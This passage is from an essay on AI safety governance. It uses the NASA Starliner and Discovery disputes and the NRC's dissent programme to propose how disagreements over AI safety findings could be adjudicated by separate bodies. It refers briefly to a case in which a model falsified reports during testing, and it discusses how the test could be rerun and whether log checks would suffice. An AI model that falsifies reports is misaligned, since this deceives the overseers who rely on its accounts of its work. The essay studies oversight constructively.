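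The dispute was therefore about whether NASA should risk losing a shuttle, which the head of the agency was entitled to decide. An AI developer's chief executive has a weaker claim to make the final decision when the potential losses fall on people outside the company. Discovery flew that July and returned safely, but this is little evidence of who was right, since even a serious risk may not cause an accident on a particular flight.

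### Starliner and the burden of proof

The same system worked less well in 2024. Five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the crew should return in it. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes NASA's later investigation, which found that the Technical Authorities felt "undervalued or ignored". It took what the investigators called "governance intervention" to ensure further analysis before the final decision.

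Roulette reported that one official told investigators there was no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had a written appeal procedure, so publishing one is evidently not enough. The Space Review's *We failed them* adds that some staff felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

NASA eventually brought Starliner home empty and left the astronauts on the station. A thruster in the crew module failed during the return, and the investigators wrote that losing one more would have killed anyone on board. The astronauts' planned eight-day trip lasted more than eight months, an expensive but recoverable delay for NASA. The outcome supports putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed when a cautious alternative exists. It is weaker evidence for the appeal system, because the Technical Authorities needed help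 from more senior officials and it is uncertain how much their objections influenced the decision.

Part of the confusion arose because NASA did not formally declare a mishap during the flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that it did so only in February 2026. According to Gizmodo, Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, said the lack of a declaration then left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the programme responsible for Starliner also began by investigating itself. The safety panel now recommends that NASA require a timely declaration in such cases. An AI developer could have a similar rule, under which a qualifying finding would automatically open a dispute, start the deadlines and identify who decides.

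### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets its staff challenge technical decisions. When the NRC's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), a panel of three heard each case. Management chose two members, and the panel's chair picked the third from a list the dissenter supplied.

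The auditors interviewed 27 employees with experience of the process. Of the 21 who gave an opinion, 11 thought it was ineffective, and only 9 of the 27 believed the agency had directly addressed their concerns. The first stage was supposed to take 49 days, but only one of the seven offices examined met the suggested milestones. One employee's formal dissent had been open for about nine years. Another employee complained that a panel member effectively had to check his own earlier calculations.

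Employees also strongly believed that filing a dissent would harm their careers, though 18 of those interviewed said they would use the process again. The audit is now 26 years old, and people who challenge their managers and lose may judge the process harshly, but a nine-year delay is not just their perception.

The complaints about speed continue. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, Lutz and Cole (2025) drew on a workshop with former NRC officials to recommend faster decisions, ways to resolve disputes without escalation, and effort proportional to each issue's safety significance. Their organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants quicker reactor licensing, so it has reason to see dissent as an obstacle. Its recommendations would still suit AI, where a dispute about wording may take a day to resolve, while one about sabotage may require a month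 of experiments.

Experience at NASA and the NRC suggests that a separate line of appeal can get a technical objection heard, but only if it has real deadlines, protects the dissenter and uses a panel that management does not control. AI developers sell the product in dispute, so they should add a final appeal to someone outside the company for serious findings.

### Dividing the work by question

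A system could assign each of the four questions to a body with the right skills, rather than have all the adjudicators vote on the whole dispute.

| Question | Who would answer it | How |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | An embedded evaluator | Examine the complete transcripts and logs |
| What does the behaviour show about the model? | A government testing institute | Rerun the test under altered conditions |
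| Does the framework's wording cover it? | A small panel with legal training | Interpret the text, resolving real ambiguity against the developer that wrote it |
| Was the response adequate? | A regulator or, until one exists, a board committee that can halt releases | Take advice from security engineers and decide how much risk may remain |

In the case of the falsified reports, the two sides would agree on what the model did. The institute would rerun the test with more realistic materials while the panel considered the wording. The regulator or board committee would then decide whether log checks were enough.

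The strongest objection is that a finding would have to survive every stage. This amounts to a unanimity rule, under which the developer would need to win only one stage. If four independent adjudicators each recognise a valid claim 70% of the time, all four will do so in 0.7⁴ = 24% of cases. Even at 90% each, about a third of valid claims would fail. Each body could also do its own job competently without anyone asking whether the model was safe.

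Two changes would weaken this objection. The system could send only the disputed questions to adjudicators, so a valid claim would often face two stages instead of four. If each stage were 90% accurate, 81% of valid claims would then succeed. The institute could also report a probability instead of a verdict. If it reported a 30% chance that the model would falsify reports in real work, the last body could still require log checks, because the burden would be small compared with the harm they might prevent.

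But the second change gives the last body much more discretion, because it would have to weigh the probability, the wording and the proposed safeguards together. If the developer could choose or dismiss that body's members, independent answers to the other three questions would offer only limited protection.
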